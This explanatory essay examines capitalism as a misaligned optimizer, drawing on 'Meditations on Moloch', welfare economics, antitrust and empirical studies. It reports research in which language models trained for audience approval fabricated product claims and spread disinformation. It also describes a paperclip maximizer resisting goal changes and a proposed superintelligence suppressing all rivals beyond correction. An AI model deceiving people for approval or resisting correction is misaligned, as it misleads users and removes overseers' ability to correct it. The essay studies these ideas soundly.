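# Markets as misaligned optimizers: capitalism in "Meditations on Moloch"

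## The argument about capitalism in "Meditations on Moloch"

*Meditations on Moloch* is a long essay by Scott Alexander, the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. It is about why some arrangements persist even though almost everyone involved dislikes them. Alexander's explanation is that competition sustains them, because each person would lose by dropping out alone. He works through fourteen cases, including arms races and cancer. Capitalism is the fifth, and he returns to it at length later because it is also one of his main examples of competition doing people good.

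The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's 1956 poem "Howl". In the Bible, Moloch is the god to whom Canaanites sacrificed children, and Ginsberg denounces him in the second part of the poem for destroying the people whose breakdowns fill the first part. Moloch is commonly read as an economic system. He stands for the physical and psychological effects of American capitalism in EBSCO's *Howl by Allen Ginsberg*, and for the evils of capitalist society in Queen Mary University of London's *Howl by Allen Ginsberg*. Alexander grants that capitalism is a big part of what Moloch represents but thinks the reading doesn't quite fit, because putting "capitalism" in place of "Moloch" makes nonsense of some of the odder lines, such as the one about a cloud of sexless hydrogen.

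Speaking to a class in 1995, Ginsberg said that Moloch starts out as an external divinity, which he identified with hyper-industrialization, and becomes "Moloch within the mind" by the end (Allen Ginsberg Project, *Georgian Court Q & A*, 2024). Alexander instead uses the name for the pressure that makes competitors give up what they value in order to keep up with one another. He finds that pressure in capitalism, but also among governments that buy missiles they hope never to fire.

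### Optimization with and without a mind

An optimization process is anything that reliably pushes the world toward outcomes that score high on some measure, whether or not it has a mind. For example, someone playing against a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its next move.

Evolution is the usual example of an optimization process without a mind. Genes that lead to more copies of themselves become more common, and over millions of years this alone has produced rabbits that seem built to evade foxes and foxes that seem built to catch rabbits. In *An Alien God*, an essay whose central image Alexander borrows, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares evolution to the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, immensely powerful but without foresight or kindness. His examples are cruelties that could be removed with almost no effect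 on reproduction. Ichneumon wasps, for instance, paralyze caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive. A wasp that also anesthetized its prey would leave no more offspring than one that didn't, so selection has never favored the anesthetic.

The other comparison is to a mind, the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It has no ill will toward anyone. Its programmers made a mistake in designing its goals, and it is capable enough for that mistake to matter.

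An optimization process is misaligned when it pushes toward a measure that differs from what the people affected by it value. The paperclip maximizer is misaligned, and so is evolution by human standards. Calling a market misaligned means that it pushes toward profit, which is at best a measurable proxy for serving people, and that nobody steers the market as a whole.

### The general principle

Alexander states his principle most fully just after the last of the fourteen examples. Some group competes for X, which might be food, sales, votes or military strength. An opportunity arises to give up some other value in exchange for more X. The competitors who take it prosper, and the others follow them or die out. Once everyone who remains has made the trade, their relative standing is about what it was at the start, but the value is gone. The process repeats with each new opportunity until there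 is nothing left to trade.

A situation of this kind is called a multipolar trap. Competitors each give up something they value to keep up, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed not to. In *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, Liv Boeree treats "Moloch" and "multipolar trap" as names for the same thing. The entry *Moloch* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, uses game theory to define the trap as a bad Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can do better by changing course alone.

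One of the fourteen cases is a numerical example, which Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's point-by-point reply, sets out in full. A lake holds 1,000 separately owned fish farms, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699 each. Each owner gains $299 by switching off, however many others are filtering, so they switch off their filters one after another until nobody earns anything.

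Alexander's fourth case, about rats, doesn't require anyone to calculate their own advantage, as the fish farmers do. A few rats arrive on an island full of food, where they live at leisure and compose great works of art. They have a dozen children each, and so do the children, until the island holds ten thousand rats and can feed no more. From then on, some of every generation must die. One sect gives up art to spend the time scrounging for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. This small advantage is enough for the sect to displace the artists. To use an invented figure, if the sect leaves 5 percent more survivors per generation than the artists do, it will grow from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 190 generations, even if no artist changes her mind.

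The same goes for any other scruple. If one sect limits itself to two children per couple to ease the crowding, the descendants of other sects replace it. If rat scientists warn that the nuts are running out, rats who keep eating freely outcompete those who ration themselves. Alexander offers the island as the pure case and admits that real evolution is not quite this Malthusian (after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it strains the food supply).

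The last four of his fourteen examples, which concern education, science, government corruption and Congress, are less grim. The competition in them is too weak to reduce anyone to subsistence, but nobody is in a position to switch to the better arrangement that everyone can see.

### The sweatshop owner

Capitalism, like the rats, is an example of intense competition. Alexander imagines a sweatshop owner in a cutthroat industry who sells garments at a minimal profit. He may want to pay his workers more or give them better conditions, but higher wages would raise his prices, cheaper rivals would take his customers, and he would go bankrupt. Many of his rivals may feel the same way, but that makes no difference unless they all have an ironclad guarantee that none of them will undercut the rest. Here X is the ability to sell cheaply, and the value sacrificed for it is decent treatment of workers.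 Once every firm has cut wages, profits are as thin as before.

Alexander concludes from this that companies in sufficiently intense competition must abandon every value except profit or be replaced by companies that already have. He likens the result to natural selection, in that firms that customers buy from survive, expand and attract imitators, while the rest go under. This conclusion depends heavily on the competition being sufficiently intense, and how many real firms face such competition is a separate question.

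Nintil objects to the comparison with evolution. Evolution is mindless trial and error over enormous stretches of time, whereas people design companies on purpose, learn from each other's successes, and can see a shortage coming and prepare for it. This is true, and it lets markets adapt far faster than evolution does, but it does less to undermine the argument about traps. The fish farmers can see where they are heading, and seeing it gives none of them a reason to keep a filter running. Foresight does give them the chance to strike a bargain, but Alexander counts bargains separately, as one of the things that prevent these traps.

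Alexander's argument doesn't depend on capitalists being greedy, though he says they sometimes are. The sweatshop owner in his example isn't greedy but still pays low wages, and a saint in the same position would have to do the same or go out of business. Alexander says he knows very little about Marx, but adds that Marx understood this point well and that people who reduce his views to "capitalists are greedy" do him a disservice.

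Alexander does not believe that some hidden will wants wages low. He asks his readers to imagine a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen, including the leaders, could hate these rules, and the rules would still endure because each citizen expects the others to enforce them. No tyrant runs this system. Alexander wants to give it a demon's name because picturing it as an agent shows how far it is from being one. Nintil answers that in any real country a family would agree over dinner not to kill each other, and the agreement would spread from household to household. That is probably true, but those citizens would have found a way to coordinate, which the citizens in Alexander's example don't have.

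### What holds the traps back

Taken by itself, the principle implies that everyone should already be living at subsistence. Most people are not, and Alexander gives four reasons.

The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they could want, so for a while they don't need to fight over it. Alexander thinks humanity is living through a similar period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dream time", and that this lets people spend time on art and philosophy. The second is physical limits. A slaveholder who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so even one who cares only about profit has reason not to treat them as badly as possible. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom because it was more profitable.

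The third, "utility maximization", matters most for capitalism. Economists use "utility" to mean how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences. Alexander argues that some competitions reward whoever satisfies other people's preferences. Companies win partly by pleasing customers, and politicians partly by pleasing voters. He calls this one of civilization's greatest advances and the reason capitalist democracies have so outperformed other systems.

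"Meditations on Moloch" gives the example of a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to the United States. Its owners are competing with other plantations to survive and would sacrifice almost anything for a slight edge. But they can't let the coffee get much worse without losing their American customers, or cut wages or conditions very far without losing their Ethiopian workers. To beat the other plantations, they also have to find ways to attract workers and customers that don't cost too much.

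Alexander thinks this happy state of affairs is fragile. It lasts until what he calls an uncoupling, the point at which raising the proxy no longer requires serving the value it stood for. He describes several that could happen on the plantation:

- The owners discover a toxic pesticide that increases the yield and makes customers sick. The customers don't know about it, and the government has not yet regulated it.
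- A baby boom leaves five workers competing for each job, so the owners can lower wages and worsen conditions until they reach physical limits.
- Someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person can, and the owners fire the pickers.
- The plantation occupies the habitat of a rare bird, or the burial ground of a tribe that supplies none of its workers, or it adds to global warming. The people who mind are neither buying the coffee nor picking it.

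Economists would not group all four together or call every one a market failure. For Alexander, all four are cases where the owners' profit no longer depends on somebody's welfare.

Alexander makes the same argument about democracy, where votes are a proxy for good government but can reward bad policy. He thinks ever-longer prison sentences are bad policy, but a politician who shortens them risks headlines if a released inmate kills someone. When he wrote, Congress had an approval rating of 9 percent, but among people who knew who their own representative was, 62 percent approved of that person. Each member gets re-elected by looking after one district at the expense of the others.

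Coordination is the fourth restraint, and the only one Alexander calls a good reason. It means agreement plus a way to enforce it. A government can require filters on the lake and fine owners who switch them off, and students who shun cheats do something similar on a small scale. But the people who run governments, guilds and churches also compete for jobs and status, so the institutions that free others from traps can fall into traps of their own. Handing everything to one ruler would end that competition but risk producing a Stalin. Alexander considers the choice between these dangers a really hard problem and does not settle it.

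### Technology and the Gardener

He expects the restraints to weaken, because technology keeps creating new opportunities to sacrifice something for a competitive advantage. Drugs that replace sleep would remove a physical limit on how hard an employer can work people. If minds could run as software and copy themselves, the copies would multiply until they used up any excess resources. Robots that outdo people at every job would leave most people with nothing to offer as workers and little to spend as customers, so businesses could no longer make money by satisfying them. He thinks technology could both help and hinder coordination. The internet helps people organize, but it also gives them untraceable ways of selling things that no government can stop, and no agreement would bind a superintelligence with more power than everybody else put together.

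Alexander thinks a single country cannot solve this by isolating itself, because its rivals would keep competing with it. It would have to compete too, spend more and more of its wealth on keeping them out, or lose. He sees one likely ending as a paperclip maximizer or something like it. The other, which he takes from Hanson, is a contest among software copies of human minds that edit themselves to remove whatever does not help them compete.

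His remedy is to build a superintelligence that shares human values, a "Gardener", and let it end competition everywhere. He takes from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* the idea that machines able to design smarter machines could improve so fast that the first one would leave all rivals far behind and could then suppress them permanently. That permanence makes the plan both attractive and dangerous. A Gardener is a paperclip maximizer with a better goal, and if its designers got the goal wrong, nobody would have the power to correct it. The proposal also depends on a forecast about AI that the account of capitalism does not need, so a reader could accept everything he says about the coffee plantation and still reject the Gardener.

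## When profit serves people and when it does not

In Alexander's coffee plantation example, the pursuit of profit serves customers and workers until something separates profit from their interests. Economists have studied in detail when that happens, starting from the first welfare theorem, which gives conditions under which no one in a market can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

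### What a competitive market maximizes

The theorem concerns a market in equilibrium, where everyone can buy and sell as much as they want at current prices. Under four conditions, the outcome is Pareto efficient (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), meaning that no rearrangement could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off:

- Competition is perfect, so no buyer or seller can influence the price.
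- Everyone knows what they are buying and selling.
- There is a market for everything people care about.
- There are no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to the transaction.

Suppose coffee sells for $5 a pound. Anyone who values another pound at more than $5 buys it, and any grower who can produce another pound for less than $5 does so. Once they have all stopped, nobody values another pound at more than it would cost to grow. The same goes for every other good, and for labor. The reasoning fails if buyers misjudge the coffee, if the grower's costs leave out damage to a neighbor, or if one grower is big enough to raise the price by holding back supply.

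Efficiency in this sense is a weak standard. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be efficient, because any transfer would make the owner worse off.

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that a competitive equilibrium maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, given the available resources and technology. Each person's weight is 1 divided by their marginal utility of income, or how much an extra dollar matters to them. An extra dollar usually matters less to the rich, so their utility gets more weight. As Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Negishi's paper puts it, the greatest weight goes to the desires of those with the least need. If utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, a person's weight is their wealth, according to another Equitable Growth *Must-Read*.

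Suppose a man with $1 million and a woman with $10,000 are bidding for the only dose of a medicine. He would pay up to $200, and she would pay up to $100. With logarithmic utility, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to her, so giving up $100 would hurt her about fifty times as much as giving up $200 would hurt him. By that measure she needs the medicine about fifty times as much, but he gets it for a little over $100. In Negishi's sum, his utility has a hundred times the weight of hers, so his much smaller benefit counts for about twice as much as hers.

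This outcome is efficient. If a charity gave her the dose, she would be better off selling it to him for $150, and he would gladly buy it. Her problem is that she is poor. If she were richer, she would have outbid him. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, makes the same point about food. People can express their needs in a market only as far as their money allows, so at the extreme the poor starve while the rich eat more. He blames the combination of exchange and gross inequality, not exchange alone, and thinks markets would work best among people with roughly similar amounts to spend.

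A market maximizes Negishi's sum without anyone having to aim at it. The equilibrium determines the sum's weights along with the prices, and a different distribution of property would produce different weights. Some climate economists use these weights as a goal in their models, but Elizabeth Stanton has argued that the resulting advice would be optimal only in a world where global redistribution was impossible. The second *Must-Read* objects that this is too generous, since even in such a world a good policy would count everyone's utility equally.

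Each firm tries to maximize profit, but the market as a whole doesn't quite do so, because perfect competition removes any profit above the normal return. Shalizi adds that profits are claims on what other people produce, and that maximizing claims on itself isn't a sensible goal for an economy.

The theorem poses a problem for "Meditations on Moloch" because the cutthroat competition Alexander fears is close to perfect competition, the economist's best case for efficiency, though not for fairness. But it doesn't refute him, because several of his examples violate one of its conditions and others concern things it doesn't cover.

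### Sorting the essay's examples

The toxic pesticide is a case of hidden information. George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" explained the problem using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average gets worse and buyers offer even less. Something similar can happen with the coffee. Suppose growing it without the pesticide costs 20 cents a pound more, and customers would pay a dollar more to avoid getting sick. If they can't tell the two kinds apart, they will pay the same for both, and the careful grower will make 20 cents a pound less. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways around this, since each gives the buyer some reason to believe the seller.

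The loss of the rare bird is an externality, because the price doesn't include the harm to the people who want to protect it. The same is true of the burial ground and the plantation's contribution to global warming. Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in the early twentieth century, proposed taxing such activities by the amount of harm they do to others, so that the producer has to take that harm into account.

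Alexander describes looking down on Las Vegas from a tall building and wondering what philosophy could endorse it. He thinks casinos exist because the brain's reward system makes slightly losing bets feel like slightly winning ones, and somebody could get rich from this. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller generalized this idea in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). They argue that if someone can profit from a weakness people have, then in a competitive market someone will, just as shoppers soon fill any checkout line that is noticeably shorter. The welfare theorem does not rule this out, because it measures what is good for people by what they choose, and a gambler who knows the odds and keeps playing violates none of its conditions.

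The baby boom is not a market failure in the standard sense. When wages fall, the workers' loss goes to the plantation's owners or to coffee drinkers, and there is still no change that would make everyone better off. Because the workers are poorer, their utility also gets less weight in Negishi's sum, just when they need more help. A robot that replaces the pickers can have the same kind of effect. Economists can call such changes efficient while agreeing that they are terrible for the people who lose from them, and the usual remedies, such as income transfers, make someone else worse off.

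### The fish farms

The polluted lake is a special kind of externality because the people who cause the harm also suffer it. Each month, an unfiltered farm costs every farm on the lake $1, while a filter costs its owner $300, so an owner always gains $299 by switching his filter off.

Any charge above $299 a month on an unfiltered farm therefore makes filtering the cheaper choice. If every owner then filters, nobody pays the charge, and each owner earns $700 instead of nothing. Pigou's rule would set the charge at $999, the harm one farm does to the other 999, but any figure above $299 has the same effect on this lake because a filter is either on or off.

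The owners could partly solve the problem by themselves. If *k* farms agree to filter and the rest don't, each member of the pact earns *k* − 300 dollars, so members do better than they would with no filters once more than 300 farms have joined. With 800 members, each member earns $500 and each of the 200 outsiders earns $800. But a member who quits still gains $299, as long as the others keep filtering. The members could remove that temptation by agreeing that everyone will stop filtering if anyone does. With all 1,000 farms in the pact, quitting would then cost an owner $700, but one careless owner would be enough to end the arrangement.

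### The sweatshop and the antitrust lawsuit

Alexander presents the sweatshop as the same kind of trap as the lake, but a rule requiring filters on the lake makes every owner better off, whereas an agreement to raise garment workers' pay leaves some people worse off. Suppose every garment factory agrees to pay its workers $1 more per shirt. In an industry with minimal profits, the price of a shirt will rise by about a dollar. The owners end up roughly where they were, the workers gain, and the shoppers pay for it. If shoppers then buy fewer shirts, some workers lose their jobs. The agreement may still be worth having. If a dollar matters twenty times as much to a garment worker as to a shopper, moving it from one to the other does a lot of good by any standard that counts them equally.

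Owners who can agree on wages can also agree on prices and keep the extra money, which gives courts another reason to distrust pacts among producers. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to fix prices, even with a good motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, decided in 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. This is close to Alexander's argument about the sweatshop. The Supreme Court rejected the association's defense, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by saying that competition itself is harmful.

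AI companies now face a version of this problem. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down for safety. Leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies slowing down together, but not to one company slowing down on its own. They cite a July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. In it, senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which fits Alexander's description of a multipolar trap.

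Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work needn't wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

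Whether a slowdown is more like the filters or more like a cartel depends on how dangerous the race is. If the race risks a disaster that would harm everyone, subscribers share in the benefit of slowing down. If the danger is slight, they get weaker models for the same fee while the companies save money. The competition looks the same to the companies in both cases, so finding a trap doesn't show that a pact would serve the public. Public regulation would avoid part of the legal problem, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for it.

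### Optimizing an incomplete proxy

Alexander thinks that people competing for X continue until they have traded away everything else they can. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove something similar about a single optimizer. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and a robot pursues a proxy that includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. It keeps making these trades until the proxy is as high as possible.

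They show that any such proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than any level one cares to name, provided two conditions hold:

- For any given level of utility, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough to do that much damage.

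Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts effort toward the proxy, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and the total is 14.1, which is less than at the start.

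If profit is the proxy, the rare bird is one of the attributes missing from it, and the model explains why pursuing profit can do so much good at first and why that good might not last. But the model fits markets only loosely, because the theorem is about one agent pursuing a fixed objective to the limit. A market has many firms whose rivalry holds down each other's profits, and customers and governments keep changing what is profitable.

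Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies also have economic counterparts. The robot could leave the attributes missing from its proxy as they are, much as a law might protect the bird's habitat. Or the person could periodically revise the proxy to include whatever currently matters most, as a Pigouvian tax does when it makes pollution count against profits. Revision reliably helps only if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions, as companies do when they lobby against a pollution tax.

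### Planners and other cold monsters

These remedies rely on government, which may not serve human ends any better than markets do. Shalizi takes up this problem in his essay on *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet economists who dream of planning an economy mathematically. Their method is linear programming, which the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped invent. The planner gives each product a weight, then finds the mix of outputs with the highest weighted total that resources and technology allow.

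Shalizi first asks whether anyone could do the computation. With the best general methods he knew of, a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and a planner must also distinguish a coat in Moscow from a coat in Smolensk. If a computer could handle 12 million variables in one second, allowing for a thousand locations would make the calculation take about a thousand years. Better computers and algorithms could shorten that, but they would not stop factory managers from lying to the planners about what they can produce, a problem for which Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy.

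Planners would still need to know what to maximize. They would need to know how many towels are worth one diaper, and so on for millions of goods, and people disagree about this. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would have to fill in the details using their own preferences. A dictator has no better idea of the right number of towels. Companies escape this difficulty because money gives them a goal that Shalizi calls "unambiguous and blinkered". Producers also learn from markets what people will and won't buy, and he knows of no other mechanism that works as well for this.

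Shalizi still thinks Marx was right that people face the market as an alien force whose ends, if it has any, are inhuman. But he thinks Marx did not sufficiently appreciate that people face all the large structures they create in this way. A bureaucracy, or even a thoroughly democratic state, can be "just as much of a cold monster as the market". Shalizi would use these structures to check one another, with more market in some places and less in others, and he expects many of the experiments to fail.

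If he is right, indifference to human values is not unique to capitalism. A critic of capitalism therefore has to show that its failures are worse than those of some alternative, or harder to correct. Markets serve birds and people with little money badly, but they work rather well when a grower needs to learn that nobody wants his coffee. Shalizi doesn't think capitalism's defenders should take much comfort from the weakness of planning, though. It means that their system has no serious competitor, and he expects the people who run it to take advantage of that by claiming more and more of what it produces.

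## Does competition force firms to give up their other values?

Alexander's account of capitalism rests on the claim that when competition is intense enough, a firm that keeps any value besides profit will lose to firms that don't. The idea is much older than his essay, and economists have worked out when it should hold and collected some evidence on whether it does.

### Pressure and selection

In the chapter on the working day in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote that the treatment of workers does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because competition subjects each capitalist to "external coercive laws". In a footnote, he gave the example of 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, that petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours. The firms said they deplored the situation but that no agreement among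 manufacturers could end it.

The potters understood their predicament, but in "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can favor profitable firms even when nobody understands how. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. Before long, the only people still driving are on that road, and an observer might think they had planned their route. Similarly, firms that happen to make money stay open, the rest close, and newcomers copy the survivors. The remaining firms look as if they had been seeking profit, even if they were guessing.

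Alexander's claim covers both mechanisms. An owner may see bankruptcy coming and cut wages, or she may refuse and be replaced by someone who pays less. But Alchian also pointed out that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones. Suppose a factory makes shirts for $9.50 each and sells them for $10. Its owner can pay her workers 40 cents more per shirt and stay in business. If competition pushes the price down to $9.60, she can afford to add less than 10 cents.

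Even at $9.50 she may have some room. Economists count a normal return on the owner's capital as a cost, so a family that owns its factory outright can accept a return of 3 percent where outside investors would demand 7. The family earns less because of its scruples and will probably expand more slowly than its rivals, but nothing forces it to close the factory.

### When competition leaves ethics alone

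*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2022) models firms whose owners care about both profit and the harm they do. Its main result is that more intense competition often doesn't change how ethically firms behave.

A doctor who refuses to write fake sick notes can keep her patients by charging less. Suppose other doctors write the notes and charge $50 a visit, and patients would pay $10 extra for a doctor who writes them. She can then charge $40 and keep the same patients. Refusing costs her $10 a patient, so she will refuse if preventing one fake note is worth more than $10 to her. If more doctors open practices nearby and the usual fee falls to $45, she can charge $35, and refusing still costs her $10 a patient.

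In the general version, each firm chooses a price *p* and a level of morality *a*. The good it does per unit sold is *W*(*a*), and α is the weight its owner puts on that good relative to profit. A unit costs *c*(*a*) to make. Customers respond to *p* + φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) is the price cut that would make up for whatever they dislike about the firm's ethics. If they prefer an ethical firm, φ falls as *a* rises. The firm then chooses *a* so that

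α*W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + φ′(*a*).

The left side of the equation is what a little more morality on each unit is worth to the owner, and the right side is what it costs her. Demand doesn't appear in the equation, so neither does the intensity of competition. Stiffer competition makes it easier to win customers by behaving badly, but it also shrinks the profit on each customer, and the two effects cancel. A cartel of like-minded firms would behave no better than competing firms and would charge more.

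The result assumes that firms can adjust their prices, that the cost of behaving well is proportional to output, and that owners care about harm in proportion to its amount. If an owner instead cares about not doing harm herself, regardless of how many customers she has, behaving well costs her less when she has fewer of them. Competition could then make her behave better or worse, depending on whether it shrinks or expands her business.

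### When competition erodes them

Now suppose that a health service fixes the fee at $60, each visit costs the doctor $30, and two doctors share the town's patients equally. If neither writes fake notes, one who starts will take all the other's patients. For each patient she gains, she earns $30 and writes two fake notes, one for the new patient and one for a patient she already had. She will refrain only if preventing a fake note is worth at least $15 to her. If the other doctor is already writing fake notes, the excuse that "if I don't do it, someone else will" is correct, because she would lose her half of the market by refusing and her patients would get their notes from the other doctor.

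With fixed prices, then, competition makes firms behave worse when customers want the bad behavior. When customers prefer good behavior, as with fair-trade coffee, competition makes firms behave better, because ethics is one of the few ways left to attract business.

The other exception is closer to Alexander's sweatshop. Suppose fees are free to move, but competition has pushed them down to $33. To keep her patients while refusing notes, the scrupulous doctor would have to charge $23. That is $7 less than a visit costs her, so she can't do it for long. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when owners differ in their scruples and cannot run at a loss, intensifying competition pushes every firm toward the conduct of the least scrupulous for-profit one. A single for-profit entrant can have this effect on a market of nonprofits. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Arnould and colleagues,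 which found that nonprofit hospitals put more weight on financial income when they faced more competition from for-profit ones.

This largely confirms the logic of the sweatshop example. But in the model, competition removes only the owner's own scruples. The values of customers, workers and investors still affect what the firm can charge and what it has to pay. If shoppers will pay 50 cents more for a shirt from a decent factory, and decent conditions add 40 cents to the cost of each shirt, even an owner who cares only about profit will run a decent factory.

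A reply, *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025), argues that markets transmit moral values imperfectly, so they produce too little ethical conduct even when some suppliers are highly ethical, and that competition then helps less ethical suppliers push the highly ethical ones out. Neither point contradicts the mathematics. The irrelevance result means that competition doesn't change how well firms behave, but they could still behave badly however much competition they face, and Dewatripont and Tirole themselves think that very ethical suppliers may need protection. How reassuring their result is about real markets depends on how many firms are profitable enough to have a choice about how they behave.

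### Three tests

Earlier experiments on whether competition makes people behave worse had conflicting results, possibly because each research team designed its own test. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited many teams to submit designs, picked 45 at random, and divided about 18,000 online participants among them. Pooling the results, they found that competition made behavior slightly worse, by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. If that figure is right, a random person from the competitive condition would behave better than a random person from the other condition about 47 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected if competition had no effect. The effect also varied considerably between designs, more than chance would explain.

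So competition doesn't seem to corrupt people much in an online experiment. But unlike Alexander's sweatshop owner, the participants in these experiments couldn't go bankrupt, so the experiments test a psychological effect that the essay's argument doesn't depend on.

In the 1990s, activists campaigned against Indonesian sweatshops that supplied brands such as Nike, Adidas and Reebok. In "Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism" (2010), the economists Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted industries and regions with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages at the targeted plants rose substantially. An earlier version of the paper estimated an increase of about 50 percent for unskilled workers, including the effect of a large rise in the minimum wage over the same period. Profits and investment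 fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on employment.

Most of the targeted plants survived large wage increases, and much of the money seems to have come out of profits, so the plants were not all on the edge of bankruptcy. The closures among smaller plants are what Alexander would predict for firms without profits to draw on. But the study doesn't show that an owner could have raised wages alone. Activists put pressure on many plants at once, and the brands had reputations to protect, so the campaigns partly substituted for the guarantee that Alexander's owner lacks.

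The third test, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), takes its name from Alexander's essay. El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning message. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate language model then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for deception and other bad behavior. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem, or a range where the two training methods gave different results.

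| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4–2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0–7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9–30.0 | 23.0 | 24.5–25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0–4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5–6.6 |
| Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2–1.4 |

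Nine of the ten pairs got worse, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a sales pitch for a watch case added a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description didn't mention. This is a small-scale example of Alchian's mechanism, because the training kept the messages that won, including some that contained lies nobody had asked for.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentations rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to between 13 and 15, with almost no gain in sales, since its trained versions beat the original in only slightly more than half of the sales contests. Llama became clearly better at selling. In a check with human buyers, 56 percent of 925 choices went to the trained model's pitch. But Llama's misrepresentations rose only a little, and on social media it got more attention and spread less disinformation.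 When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of personal biographies, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

The simulated customers also couldn't return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might use what they know from elsewhere to punish fabrications. The experiment supports the claim that selecting for a proxy such as approval can bring in dishonesty when the people giving approval can't check the facts, as with the coffee drinkers who don't know about the pesticide. The experiment doesn't show that honest sellers go out of business.

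### How strong selection on firms is

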